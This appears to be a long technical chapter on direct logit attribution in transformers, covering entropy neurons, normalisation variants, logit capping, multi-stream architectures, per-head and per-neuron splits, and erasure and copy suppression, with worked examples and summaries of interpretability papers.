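Freezing the scale hides nearly everything that some components do. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies neurons in the last MLP layer. A neuron here is one of the numbers that the layer's nonlinear function produces. The layer's second matrix multiplies this number by a fixed vector, called the neuron's output vector, and adds the result to the layer's output. A few neurons in GPT-2 small have unusually long output vectors that barely affect the relative sizes of the logits. Training penalises large weights, so we would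 not expect these vectors to stay long unless they served some purpose.

The unembedding matrix makes this possible. In GPT-2 small, about a dozen of the 768 dimensions of the residual stream have almost no effect on any logit, and these neurons write almost exclusively into them. Their output makes the stream longer, which increases the divisor in the final normalisation and shrinks all logit differences by the same factor. The probabilities become more even, and so higher in entropy, while the order of the tokens stays almost the same. Some researchers therefore call them entropy neurons, and others call them confidence neurons.

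In the four-component example, a neuron that adds the vector $(2, -2, -2, 2)$ to the stream has zero attribution, because the vector's dot product with $u = (1, 0, 0, -1)$ is zero. But the stream becomes $(4, -4, 0, 0)$, which raises the divisor from 2 to 2.83 and lowers the logit difference from 2 to 1.41. The odds of "Mary" over "John" drop from about 7.4 to 4.1. Head A's attribution also drops from 2 to 1.41, although its output has not changed.

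To measure this in real models, Stolfo and colleagues set one neuron at a time to its average value and recorded the absolute change in loss over 25,600 tokens of web text, once with the divisor recomputed and once with it frozen. The two results did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They differed substantially for six entropy neurons, and in some cases the effect with the divisor frozen was only a small fraction of the total. Stolfo and colleagues note that direct logit attribution would overlook this mechanism. They call the effect with the divisor frozen "direct", whereas Baroni and colleagues use that term for the effect with the divisor recomputed.

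Entropy neurons have been found in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. Llama uses RMSNorm, whose divisor responds to the norm of the residual stream in the same way as LayerNorm's. Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small is one of the strongest entropy neurons in that model. It makes correct predictions slightly less confident and limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong. When a 100-token passage is repeated, the model can predict the second copy with high confidence. Capping the neuron's activation on the second copy at its average from the first reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%.

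The models without LayerNorm provide a separate test, because their constant divisor should disable these neurons if they act only through the divisor. Baroni and colleagues identified the same three confidence neurons in the original GPT-2 medium and in the version without LayerNorm. Replacing each neuron's activation with its average changed the loss in the original model but not in the version without LayerNorm.

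The version without LayerNorm was also overconfident. Its average entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original, and its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.034, compared with about 0.019. (The paper prints 0.0019 for the original, which lies outside the reported confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) The researchers suspect that the loss of the confidence neurons explains only part of the overconfidence.

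Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which regulate confidence by raising or lowering each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training text. Attribution can detect these neurons because they contribute measurably to the logit difference between a common word and a rare one.

### From logit shares to probability shares

Readers often want to know how much a component added to the probability of a token. Logit shares do not convert into additive probability shares, because the effect of a logit on the probability depends on the other logits and on how large it already is. With only "Mary" and "John" as candidates, the probability of "Mary" is $1/(1 + e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the logit difference. The four attributions of 0.5, 2, −1 and 0.5 raise this probability from 50% to 88.1%. If the contributions enter one after another, with the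 scale frozen, the order determines what each one adds:

- In the order embedding, head A, head B, MLP layer, the probability changes by 12.2, 30.2, −10.7 and 6.3 percentage points.
- If the MLP layer comes first, it adds 12.2 points, and the embedding after it adds 10.9.

The embedding and the MLP layer have equal logit shares but different probability shares. Removing each contribution separately from the full total avoids choosing an order, but the resulting drops in probability add up to 43.5 percentage points, more than the actual gain of 38.1.

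Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, obtains additive probability shares for layers by using the order in which the model computes them. Let $f(h)$ be the probability of the chosen token when the model applies its final normalisation and unembedding directly to the stream $h$, as in the logit lens. The method moves in straight lines from a baseline through the streams $h_1, h_2, \ldots$ after successive layers, and assigns to layer $\ell$ the integral

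$$I_\ell = \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(h_{\ell-1} + t\,(h_\ell - h_{\ell-1})\big) \cdot (h_\ell - h_{\ell-1})\, dt = f(h_\ell) - f(h_{\ell-1}).$$

The equality is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied along a line. When the shares are added, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the final probability minus the baseline probability. The baseline is the residual stream averaged over the positions of the text. The gradient passes through the normalisation and softmax, so neither needs to be frozen.

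By default, the method evaluates only the right-hand side. A layer's share is then the difference between two successive logit lens probabilities, so its accuracy depends on whether the logit lens is meaningful at those layers. Nguyen asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for the capital of Vietnam and examined the token "anoi", the second piece of "Hanoi". Layer 16 accounts for 0.59 of the token's probability, layer 15 for 0.19 and layer 14 for 0.18. If the user leaves out a layer, the next included layer absorbs its share.

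The method gives one number per layer. In principle, the integral can be split further by replacing the last factor, $h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}$, with the output of a single head or MLP layer. These outputs add up to the full step, so their shares add up to the layer's share. Nguyen does not report such a split, and has proposed but not yet run the most important test, which is whether ablating layers with large shares lowers the probability more than ablating others.

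Nguyen also recommends component attribution in the style of direct logit attribution for measuring a layer's total causal effect. This is a mistake because direct logit attribution, like *IG-Lens*, omits a component's effects through later layers.

### RMSNorm and the placement of normalisation

In a model with RMSNorm before each layer and before the unembedding, such as Llama, freezing the root mean square of the final residual stream should make the attributions sum exactly to the logit, but small gaps occur in practice. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) reports attributions, computed with a fixed RMSNorm divisor, whose sum exceeds the true logit difference of 4.31 by 0.04. Low-precision arithmetic is one possible reason.

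The position of the normalisation can matter more than its type. The original transformer normalises the stream itself after each addition, $x^{\ell+1} = \text{Norm}(x^\ell + f(x^\ell))$, so an early component's output passes through the normalisation of every later layer. To write the logits as a sum of component contributions, the divisors of all these normalisations must stay fixed, and each component's output must go through the corresponding centrings and gains.

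Google DeepMind's technical report *Gemma 2* (2024) describes a different arrangement, with an RMSNorm on both the input and the output of every attention and MLP layer. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) calls the design sandwich normalisation. The stream remains a plain sum, but each layer normalises its output before adding it:

$$x^{\text{after}} = x^{\text{before}} + \text{RMSNorm}\big(f(\text{RMSNorm}(x^{\text{before}}))\big).$$

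Attribution to a whole attention layer still requires freezing only the final divisor, provided the layer's output is recorded after normalisation. Attribution to individual heads requires freezing one more number per attention layer, because the layer sums its heads' outputs and then divides the sum by its root mean square $\rho$. A head's contribution to the stream is $\gamma' \odot a^h / \rho$, where $\gamma'$ is the gain of the output normalisation. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so splitting a prediction into contributions from heads requires freezing 26 of these divisors plus the final one.

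Output normalisation also makes each head's contribution depend on the other heads in its layer. If only one head in a layer had a nonzero output, doubling that output would leave the layer's contribution unchanged. Deleting one of several heads changes $\rho$ and so rescales the others, even before any later component's output changes.

Gemma 3 also normalises the outputs of its layers, as *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) describes. Gema and colleagues study two Gemma 3 models, but neither their formula nor their list of adaptations for Gemma 3 includes this step. The omission affects comparisons between heads in different layers because the divisors and gains differ between layers. On Gemma-3-27B, ablating the 20 heads with the highest attribution scores damaged retrieval less than ablating 20 heads chosen by attention weights alone. The missing normalisation may have contributed,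 but it cannot fully explain this result, since the attribution score did better on Gemma-3-12B.

### Soft-capped logits

Gemma 2 also limits its logits. If $o_t$ is the raw logit of token $t$, the model outputs

$$z_t = 30 \tanh(o_t / 30),$$

which always lies between −30 and 30. It applies the same function with a limit of 50 to attention scores. The cap on attention scores needs no extra treatment in direct logit attribution, because the recorded head outputs already reflect it. The cap on the final logits comes after the unembedding, so ordinary attributions add up to the raw difference $o_a - o_b$ and generally miss the difference between the actual logits.

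Capping turns raw logits of 24 and 20 into 19.92 and 17.48, which shrinks their difference from 4 to 2.44. For raw logits of 4 and 0, the difference only falls from 4 to 3.98. With capping, adding the same amount to all raw logits changes the probabilities, a point that *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) makes about training with capped logits. For example, adding 1 to both 24 and 20 lowers the capped difference from 2.44 to 2.34. A component that raises all logits equally can therefore affect the model's confidence even though it contributes nothing to the raw logit difference.

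To make the sum exact again, we can also freeze $g_a$ and $g_b$, where $g_t = z_t / o_t$ is the factor by which the cap shrinks the logit of token $t$ in the recorded run. Replacing the direction $w_a - w_b$ with $g_a w_a - g_b w_b$, and scaling the constant terms in the same way, makes the attributions add up to the capped difference. A simpler option is to explain the raw difference and label it as such. The raw difference has the same sign as the capped one because the cap preserves the order of the logits.

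The cap also makes linear approximations less accurate. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) used a first-order approximation to predict the largest effect that one type of intervention can have on a model's output. The median prediction error was 28% for Gemma 2 and between 2.1% and 5.6% for models without a cap. Removing the cap eliminated most of the difference. This experiment did not test direct logit attribution, but attribution with frozen $g_t$ also treats the cap as linear, so it does not reliably predict what happens when the logits change a lot.

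### Several residual streams

Some architectures replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, start with $n$ copies of the embedding. Each attention or MLP layer reads a weighted sum of the streams, writes its output to all of them with different weights, and mixes the streams with one another. The model adds up the streams at the end and applies the usual final normalisation and unembedding. If the rows of $X_k$ are the $n$ streams after layer $k$, and $t_k$ is the output of that layer,

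$$X_k = A_k^\top X_{k-1} + b_k\, t_k^\top ,$$

where $A_k$ is an $n \times n$ mixing matrix and $b_k$ contains the $n$ write weights.

Mixing combines whole streams and never rearranges the entries within a vector. Each layer's output therefore reaches the final sum as the same vector times a single number:

$$x^{\text{final}} = \omega_0\, e + \sum_k \omega_k\, t_k, \qquad \omega_k = \mathbf{1}^\top A_K^\top \cdots A_{k+1}^\top\, b_k ,$$

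where $K$ is the last layer, $e$ is the embedding, and $\omega_0$ follows from the same product with a vector of ones in place of $b_k$. For example, suppose a layer writes to two streams with weights 1 and 0.5, and one later layer mixes them with a matrix whose rows are $(0.9, 0.2)$ and $(0.1, 0.8)$. The rows add up to 1.1 and 0.9, so $\omega = 1 \times 1.1 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 1.55$. Direct logit attribution multiplies the output of that layer, and of every head in it, by 1.55 before taking the dot product.

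In static hyper-connections, the weights are constants after training, so only the final divisor needs freezing. In the dynamic version, which performed better with four streams in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, the model computes the weights from the normalised streams at each position, so the write weights and mixing matrices of every layer must also be frozen at their recorded values. The read weights need no freezing, since the recorded layer outputs already reflect them. Deleting a component in a dynamic model can change both the outputs of later layers and how those layers route them between streams.

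Manifold-constrained hyper-connections, a later variant, simplify the calculation by restricting the mixing matrices. *xHC* (2026) describes this variant as practical at large scale with four streams. According to *GHC* (2026), each mixing matrix must be doubly stochastic, meaning its entries are non-negative and every row and column adds up to one. Mixing with such a matrix redistributes content between the streams but leaves their sum unchanged. If the model still adds the streams at the end, all mixing matrices drop out of $\omega_k$, and a layer's factor is the sum of its write weights. Only those weights and the final divisor then need to be frozen.

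The simplification does not apply when streams are read individually. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) applies the logit lens to each stream separately, so a component's share of each reading depends on how much of its output later layers have moved into that stream. The paper also ablates whole streams, because similarity between streams need not reflect what they do. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) likewise uses ablations and activation patching to study models with several streams.

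## Splitting heads by source position and MLP layers by neuron

An attention head's output is a sum over the positions it reads, and an MLP layer's output is a sum over its neurons. Direct logit attribution can therefore split a head's contribution to a logit by source position and an MLP layer's by neuron. The smaller contributions still add up exactly, but this requires holding more quantities at their recorded values.

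### Heads by source position

Let $\tilde{x}_j$ be the residual stream at position $j$ after the normalisation that precedes the head's layer. Leaving aside the value bias, the head's output at the last position is

$$a^h = \sum_j A_j\, W_O^h W_V^h\, \tilde{x}_j ,$$

where $A_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$. With the folded directions from before, $u' = w'_a - w'_b$, the share that passes from position $j$ through head $h$ is

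$$D_{h,j} = \frac{A_j \; u' \cdot W_O^h W_V^h\, \tilde{x}_j}{s} .$$

This formula freezes the attention pattern, the divisor inside $\tilde{x}_j$ and the final divisor $s$. Because the pattern is fixed, the result does not explain why the head attended where it did.

In the four-component example, head A had a share of 2. Suppose it read from these positions:

| Position | Attention weight | OV output | Share |
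|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 0.6 | (4, 0, 0, −4) | 2.4 |
| "John" | 0.3 | (−2, 0, 0, 2) | −0.6 |
| All others (average) | 0.1 | (2, 0, 0, −2) | 0.2 |
| Sum | 1 | | 2 |

The head pays considerable attention to "John", but what it copies from there counts against "Mary". Attention weights alone would not reveal this.

If the value bias stays in the head, each position receives a share of it proportional to its attention weight. If the software has moved the bias to the attention layer, it isn't assigned to any position. For the 14-token name sentence, GPT-2 small's 144 heads have 2,016 of these shares.

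### Positions and tokens

By the middle layers, the stream at a source position contains not only the token's embedding but also what earlier heads copied from other positions and what earlier MLP layers computed. In "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", early MLP layers can add facts about the Colosseum to the stream at the last token of "Colosseum". A later head may then read "Italy" from that position, although the token's embedding does not contain it.

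Information about the Colosseum can also move to the position of "country", where a later head reads it. The formula attributes the contribution to the position of "country", even though the information came from the subject. We can test for this by blocking attention from one group of positions to another and recomputing the attributions. Tracing the information back algebraically requires paths through several components.

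### Neurons and learned features

For an ordinary MLP layer, let $r_n$ be the input weights of neuron $n$, $b_n$ its bias and $w_n$ its output vector. With $\tilde{x}$ as the normalised stream at the last position, the layer writes

$$m = \sum_n g_n w_n + b, \qquad g_n = \phi(r_n \cdot \tilde{x} + b_n),$$

where $\phi$ is the nonlinear function and $b$ is the output bias. The neuron's share is $g_n\,(u' \cdot w_n)/s$. Here the activation $g_n$ stays at its recorded value, so the formula does not explain what made the neuron active.

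A layer's share can be small because large neuron shares of opposite sign partly cancel. The example's MLP layer writes $(0, 0, 1, -1)$ and has a share of 0.5. It could have two active neurons, one writing $(1, 0, 1, -2)$ with a share of 1.5 and the other writing $(-1, 0, 0, 1)$ with a share of −1.

Many newer models use gated MLP layers, in which each activation is a product of two terms:

$$g_n = \phi(r_n \cdot \tilde{x})\,(q_n \cdot \tilde{x}),$$

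with a second set of input weights $q_n$. The output formula stays the same, and freezing the product is enough. But the second term can be negative, so a gated neuron can push a logit up on one prompt and down on another. GPT-2's nonlinear function never goes below about −0.17, so its neurons push strongly in only one direction. For a gated neuron, the output weights alone do not determine the sign of its effect.

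Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network, trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Applied to the MLP layer's output, it gives

$$m = \sum_i f_i d_i + b_{\text{dec}} + \epsilon ,$$

where $f_i$ is the recorded activation of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its dictionary vector, $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant and $\epsilon$ is the reconstruction error. A feature's share is $f_i\,(u' \cdot d_i)/s$. The error needs its own share, $u' \cdot \epsilon/s$, or the total will be wrong.

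A good reconstruction can still miss much of the attribution. If the autoencoder reconstructs $(0, 0, 1, -1)$ as $(0.1, 0, 0.8, -0.6)$, the error's squared length is only about 10% of the vector's, but the error accounts for 0.15 of the vector's attribution of 0.5, or 30%. Transcoders, which replace the whole MLP computation, raise further questions.

### Two sources of a recalled fact

Chughtai and colleagues used the split by source position to study how a model recalls facts. They wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as "is in the country of" and "plays the sport of". They kept only prompts where the correct answer was among Pythia-2.8b's ten highest logits. For each head, they separately added up the attributions from the subject's tokens ("The Colosseum") and from the relation's tokens ("is in the country of").

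On average, a subject head receives more than ten times as much attribution from the subject as from the relation. For a relation head, the ratio is reversed, and mixed heads fall in between. The researchers acknowledge that these boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. The formulas in their appendix apply LayerNorm to each piece separately, but a footnote treats it as a scaling factor, which is consistent with dividing by the frozen scale.

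Subject heads often retrieve facts that are irrelevant to the question in the prompt. When the question is which country Michael Jordan is from, a subject head still raises the logit of "basketball". To study what these heads write separately from where they attend, the researchers set the attention weight on the subject's last token to one and applied the OV weights. For athletes, head 9 in layer 21 usually produced their sport, and for the Colosseum it produced "fight".

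The MLP layers at the last position, like the relation heads, instead raise the logits of many possible answers. For the Eiffel Tower, the summed MLP outputs favoured "Niger" and the first piece of "Burkina Faso" over "France". The two kinds of contribution combine in the final logits. After the Colosseum prompt, the model ranked "Italy" first, with support from both, followed by "Albania", which fits only the relation, and "Rome", which fits only the subject.

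The next table gives each mechanism's share of the correct answer's mean-centred logit over the whole dataset, leaving out several components with negative contributions. It also gives the increase in loss for three relations when the researchers removed only the mechanism's direct path to the logits, which prevents later layers from compensating.

| Measure | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLP layers |
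|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of logit | 18% | 24% | 27% | 30% |
| Loss increase, "is in the country of" | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| Loss increase, "plays the sport of" | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| Loss increase, "has the primary macronutrient of" | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

Each removal raised the loss for all eight relations in the experiment, but the size of the increase varied greatly. An increase of 11% or 17% is weak support for the paper's claim that every mechanism matters significantly in each case.

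A single head can contribute through both sources because it can attend to both and apply the same OV weights to each. Head 15 in layer 22 specialises in sports and communication. On the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, it added 0.40 to the logit of "basketball" from the subject and 1.03 from the relation. At the relation positions, "games" scored slightly higher, at 1.08, but over all positions "basketball" scored 1.43 and "games" 1.35.

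The relation positions may contain information about the subject. In head 22 of layer 23, "Italy" was the top token from the relation positions of the Colosseum prompt, although the words "is in the country of" do not favour Italy. When the researchers blocked attention from earlier relation tokens to the subject, "Italy" dropped to sixteenth in that ranking.

They repeated this test on 18 combinations of head and prompt. The correct answer ranked lower in 11, higher in three and the same in four. It fell 167 places on average, but in one combination it fell 2,860 places from an already very low rank. In the other 17 it fell nine places on average, so the evidence for this movement of information is weaker than the overall average suggests.

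A relation head in a larger model, Pythia-6.9b, gives a clearer example. It favoured basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham while attending only to the relation. When the researchers blocked attention from the relation to the subject, the head produced much the same set of sports for every player. Its output at first had therefore depended on information about the subject that attention had moved to the relation positions.

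### Heads and neurons in a Sudoku model

In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step Sudoku solutions, using 729 tokens that each place one digit in one cell. The model solves 97.5% of unseen puzzles. At the end of the list of clues, some middle-layer heads attend mainly to particular rows, columns or boxes.

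The researchers projected these heads' outputs onto the unembedding directions of the placement tokens. They compared boards where a column already contained a digit with boards where it did not. A head covering three columns lowered the digit's logits throughout the column when the digit was present and raised them when it was absent. The head therefore helps eliminate digits that the rules forbid.

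To test this, they replaced the outputs of three heads with their averages and measured the logits of illegal placements. The control was another region of the same type, such as a different group of columns.

| Head | Region | Change in region | Change in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 6 | Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Layer 5, head 8 | Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Layer 6, head 3 | Box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

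The control rules out an equal rise in every logit. These changes are total effects because later layers responded to the altered outputs. As Kniazev and Fijalkow point out, the heads read the accumulated residual stream at each clue's position, not just the clue.

The final MLP layer contains 91 neurons that detect when only one digit is possible in a particular cell. Of the 81 cells, 71 have one such neuron and ten have two. In the stream entering this layer, the correct digit already ranks first among the nine options for its cell in 98.77% of cases. Projecting the neurons' output vectors showed that they raise the logits of all nine digits in the cell by an average of 3.00, with almost no effect on other empty cells.

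The contrast token therefore determines whether attribution identifies these neurons. Their shares are close to zero when comparing two digits in the same cell, but large when comparing two cells. The neurons help determine which cell the model fills next.

The researchers ran an ablation test on boards with two such cells. They took the neuron or neurons for the cell the model was about to fill and replaced their activation with an average. The logit for the correct placement fell by 11.4 and its probability fell by 0.59, while the logit for the other cell rose by 0.66. The paper describes 3.00 as the boost from a firing neuron, but that figure comes from the output weights alone, so it is the boost per unit of activation. A typical activation of about 3.8 would account for most of the gap between 3.00 and 11.4.

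### Retrieval heads

Retrieval heads bring information from a long text into the model's answer. An earlier method looks for heads that attend most to the token the model then produces. It misses heads that help when the answer requires an inference. For example, a head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" but raise the logit of "Yuki", the name of a person in the passage.

Gema and colleagues developed Logit-Contribution Scoring to find such heads. They hide a relevant passage of $n$ tokens, called the needle, in a context of $N$ tokens. If $\phi_j$ is the contribution from position $j$ through the head to the logit of the correct answer, without the final normalisation, the head's score is

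$$\sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j \; - \; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j .$$

The second term estimates what an equally long passage elsewhere would contribute. Subtracting it cancels effects that are the same at every position, such as a general boost to common words. In the paper's illustrative example, a 12-token needle contributes 4.7 and the other 2,988 positions together contribute 58.3. Scaled down to 12 tokens, the 58.3 becomes 0.23, so the head scores about 4.5. The final score averages this over answer tokens and prompts.

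To test the scores, the researchers replaced the queries of the highest-scoring heads with averages, which stops the heads from selecting positions by content. They measured performance on 800 new questions with ROUGE-L, which compares the wording of an answer with the correct one. On Qwen3-8B, disabling 50 heads reduced ROUGE-L from 0.401 to zero, while disabling 50 heads chosen by the earlier method reduced it to 0.292. Performance on simple factual recall and arithmetic stayed near its original level.

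Another control used the same contrast but replaced $\phi_j$ with the attention weight. Its top 50 heads reduced the score to 0.148 on Qwen3-8B. On Qwen3-32B, they reduced it to 0.346, compared with 0.077 for the full method. The two methods performed about equally on two other models, and the result reversed on Gemma-3-27B, as described earlier.

The test might seem circular, since deleting heads that write towards the answer should lower its logit. The researchers therefore also disabled the heads with the most negative scores, which they interpret as supporting the answer from outside the needle, and performance barely changed. This control only partly answers the objection, because a head that reads the needle and writes against the answer also receives a negative score, and disabling it should not harm performance.

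Gema and colleagues list three things that their direct-path score misses:

- The final normalisation rescales the head's output.
- Later attention heads may amplify or cancel it.
- Later MLP layers may turn it into support for the answer, even if it did not point towards the answer before.

They argue that a linear correction can in principle handle the first two. This works only if the divisors and attention patterns are held fixed, since a head's output can also change where later heads attend. Like all direct logit attribution, the score leaves out what heads write at earlier positions.

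A correction based on the tuned lens, which learns a linear map from each layer to the final prediction, still placed most of Gemma-3-27B's high-scoring heads in late layers, but it also identified two heads in layer 11 that the direct score had missed. Activation patching on single heads disagreed more seriously with the attribution method. The two methods' top ten heads had only two in common on Qwen3-8B and three on Gemma-3-12B. The score can therefore find a group of heads that matters for retrieval without ranking the individual heads correctly.

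### Competing instructions

A developer may tell a model to answer in English while a user asks for French. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents V-Steer, a method that uses attribution to make the model follow the developer's instruction. For every head, V-Steer sums the contributions of each instruction's tokens to the logit of the first output token, then selects the heads where the user's instruction contributes more.

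In those heads, V-Steer multiplies the stored value vectors at the developer's instruction by 3.5 and those at the user's by 0.25. With the attention pattern fixed, a head's output is linear in its value vectors, so each instruction's contribution through the head changes by the same factor as its vectors. In Llama and Qwen models, several heads share each value vector, so V-Steer edits the vector if any of those heads meets the criterion.

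The researchers compared ways of selecting heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how often the model followed the higher-priority instruction in one of the four test settings, and how often its output collapsed into repetition.

| Edited heads | Followed instruction | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | |
| Selected by attribution | 83.5% | 0.02% |
| Selected by gradients | 83.8% | 0.02% |
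| All | 83.9% | 0.29% |
| Random half | 58.6% | 0.35% |
| All except those selected by attribution | 5.4% | 0.38% |

Editing the heads that attribution did not select did not help, which supports the selection. Editing all heads worked just as well for following instructions, so the main advantage of selection is that it avoids repetition. The gradient-based method also accounts for effects through later layers, but it performed no better here.

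V-Steer selects heads according to the token that the model is about to produce, even if that token already follows the right instruction. In a test with compatible instructions, it lowered the average score by 2.0 points, but scores in two safety categories fell by 8.6 and 7.5 points. Zeng and colleagues also tested a simpler version that treats the whole system message and the whole user message as the competing instructions. This version lowered accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 66.1% to 57.6%.

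### Image patches

The same method works in vision. The model CLIP represents images and captions as vectors in a shared space. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) splits the image vector into contributions from attention heads and image patches. The patches take the place of source positions, and the vector for a text description takes the place of the unembedding direction.

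## Later layers that erase, oppose or compensate

Direct logit attribution leaves out how later layers respond to a component's output, however finely we divide that output. Those responses can cancel much of the effect that attribution credits to the component. Suppose a head contributes 2.0 to a logit difference and one later component responds to it. The table gives invented numbers for three kinds of response.

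| What the later component does | Its contribution in the normal run | Its contribution after deleting the head | Logit difference before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the negative of the head's output (erasure) | −2.0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Lowers the logit of the token that the head predicts (opposition) | −0.8 | 0 | 1.2 and 0 |
| Takes over when the head is missing (compensation) | 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 and 1.5 |

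The head's attribution is 2.0 in every row, but deleting it lowers the logit difference by 0, 1.2 or 0.5.

### Erasure in a four-layer model

A transformer's heads and neurons together have far more dimensions than the residual stream they write to. Elhage and colleagues speculated that some components therefore free up space by removing information that earlier ones wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model in the style of GPT-2 with eight heads per layer and a residual stream of 512 dimensions.

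To follow a component's output $b$ through the model, they used the projection ratio

$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2},$$

where $a$ is the residual stream at some later point. A ratio of 1 means that the stream still contains all of $b$, and a ratio of 0 means that it contains nothing along that direction. They computed it for every component on 300 random samples of the model's training data.

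The result was most striking for head 2 in layer 0 (L0H2). The ratio was close to 0 before the head wrote its output, stayed near 1 from then until the end of layer 1, and dropped to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2.

Six of the eight heads in layer 2 write in the opposite direction to L0H2. With their summed output as $a$, the median ratio was −0.907, so together they remove about 91% of what L0H2 wrote. The middle half of cases ranged from 70% to 113%, so the six heads sometimes remove more than L0H2 wrote.

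These ratios don't prove that the six heads respond to L0H2, because they might write the same vectors anyway. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the stream that the six heads use to compute their values, and left everything else in place. This raised the ratio after layer 2's attention heads from 0.12 to 0.91. They conclude that around 85% of the erasure in that layer depends on this route. The ratio still fell after layer 2, which suggests that later components erase some of the output too.

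Next they compared L0H2's contribution with the erasing heads' contribution to the logit difference between the model's two most likely next tokens, at every position in 30 samples of training text. For the erasing heads, they counted only the part of the output that disappears when L0H2's output is removed from the values. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.70 and a regression slope of −0.61, so on average the erasing heads cancel about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution.

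The 91% and 61% figures can both be right because they are measured along different directions. Suppose, ignoring normalisation, that the writing head outputs $(1, 1)$, the erasing heads output $(-1.2, -0.6)$ and the direction for the logit difference is $u = (0, 1)$. The projection of the erasing heads' output onto the writing head's output is −0.9 times the writing head's output, but the writing head contributes 1 to the logit difference and the erasing heads contribute −0.6.

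Janiak and colleagues also constructed prompts on which L0H2's attribution would be misleading. They chose four tokens whose unembedding directions align with the head's output and, for each token, wrote a prompt that makes it the model's top prediction.

| Prompt | Top two predictions | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | "bottom", "top" | 1.07 |
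| "I went to university at Michigan" | "State", "University" | 1.89 |
| A Python class whose next line begins with "def" | "__", "get" | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | "Church", "church" | 0.94 |

L0H2 received a substantial attribution on all four. When the researchers replaced the head's input with its input from 300 unrelated texts, the attribution hardly changed. L0H2 apparently favours "bottom" over "top" even when the text has nothing to do with cupboards, so it can't be using the prompt to work out the answer. When they repeated the test on the other heads with the highest attributions, those attributions changed drastically.

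This last test shows that L0H2's contribution doesn't depend on the prompt, which is a separate problem from erasure. A head that wrote a constant vector would give the same result even if no later head removed that vector, and subtracting the head's average output would correct for this. The evidence for erasure comes from the projection ratios and from patching the values, both on ordinary text.

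In this model, direct logit attribution assigns L0H2 and the erasing heads contributions of opposite sign, and the total is correct. It is a mistake to interpret L0H2's contribution without the contributions that cancel it. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers, since averaging over them can remove spurious contributions. They also recommend combining attribution with activation patching, which measures indirect effects as well. They studied one head in one small model in detail, so their results do not show how common erasure of this strength is in larger models.

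### Copy suppression

A later component can also work against an earlier one without removing its output from the stream. After "All's fair in love and", early layers of GPT-2 small predict a repetition of "love". Head 7 in layer 10 (L10H7) then attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gave this behaviour its name and argues that it is the head's main role.

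They first looked at text from OpenWebText where ablating the head increases the loss, and sampled from the 5% of completions where it has the greatest effect. In 80% of the sample, three conditions held:

- Among the ten most likely predictions at the head's input, according to the logit lens, was a token from earlier in the text.
- This token was one of the two that the head attended to most.
- It was also one of the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

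The head's weights support the same account. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token's own logit is among the ten that the OV circuit lowers most when the head attends to that token. For the QK circuit, McDougall and colleagues used a token's unembedding direction as the query, to represent a prediction of that token. The head gave its highest attention score to the same token in 95.7% of cases. In both calculations they passed the embeddings of the attended tokens through the first MLP layer, because later layers mostly receive tokens in that form.

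They then removed everything from the head except copy suppression. From each source position, they kept only the part of the output that lowers the logit of the token at that position. They also kept only the 5% of source tokens that the model predicted most strongly, and replaced the other contributions with averages. To measure what was lost, they used the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If $\bar D_{\text{kept}}$ is the mean divergence from the original predictions with this reduced head, and $\bar D_{\text{ablated}}$ is the mean divergence when an average replaces the head's whole direct effect, then

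$$1 - \frac{\bar D_{\text{kept}}}{\bar D_{\text{ablated}}} = 76.9\%.$$

Copy suppression accounts for about three quarters of the head's direct effect on the predictions. The direct effect is the relevant one because most of the head's effect on the loss is direct.

The head has a negative attribution on the name task because it lowers the logit of the correct name, though not enough to change the model's answer. On ordinary text, however, it reduces the loss, and removing its direct effect turns the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. A negative attribution on one task therefore doesn't mean that removing the component would improve the model.

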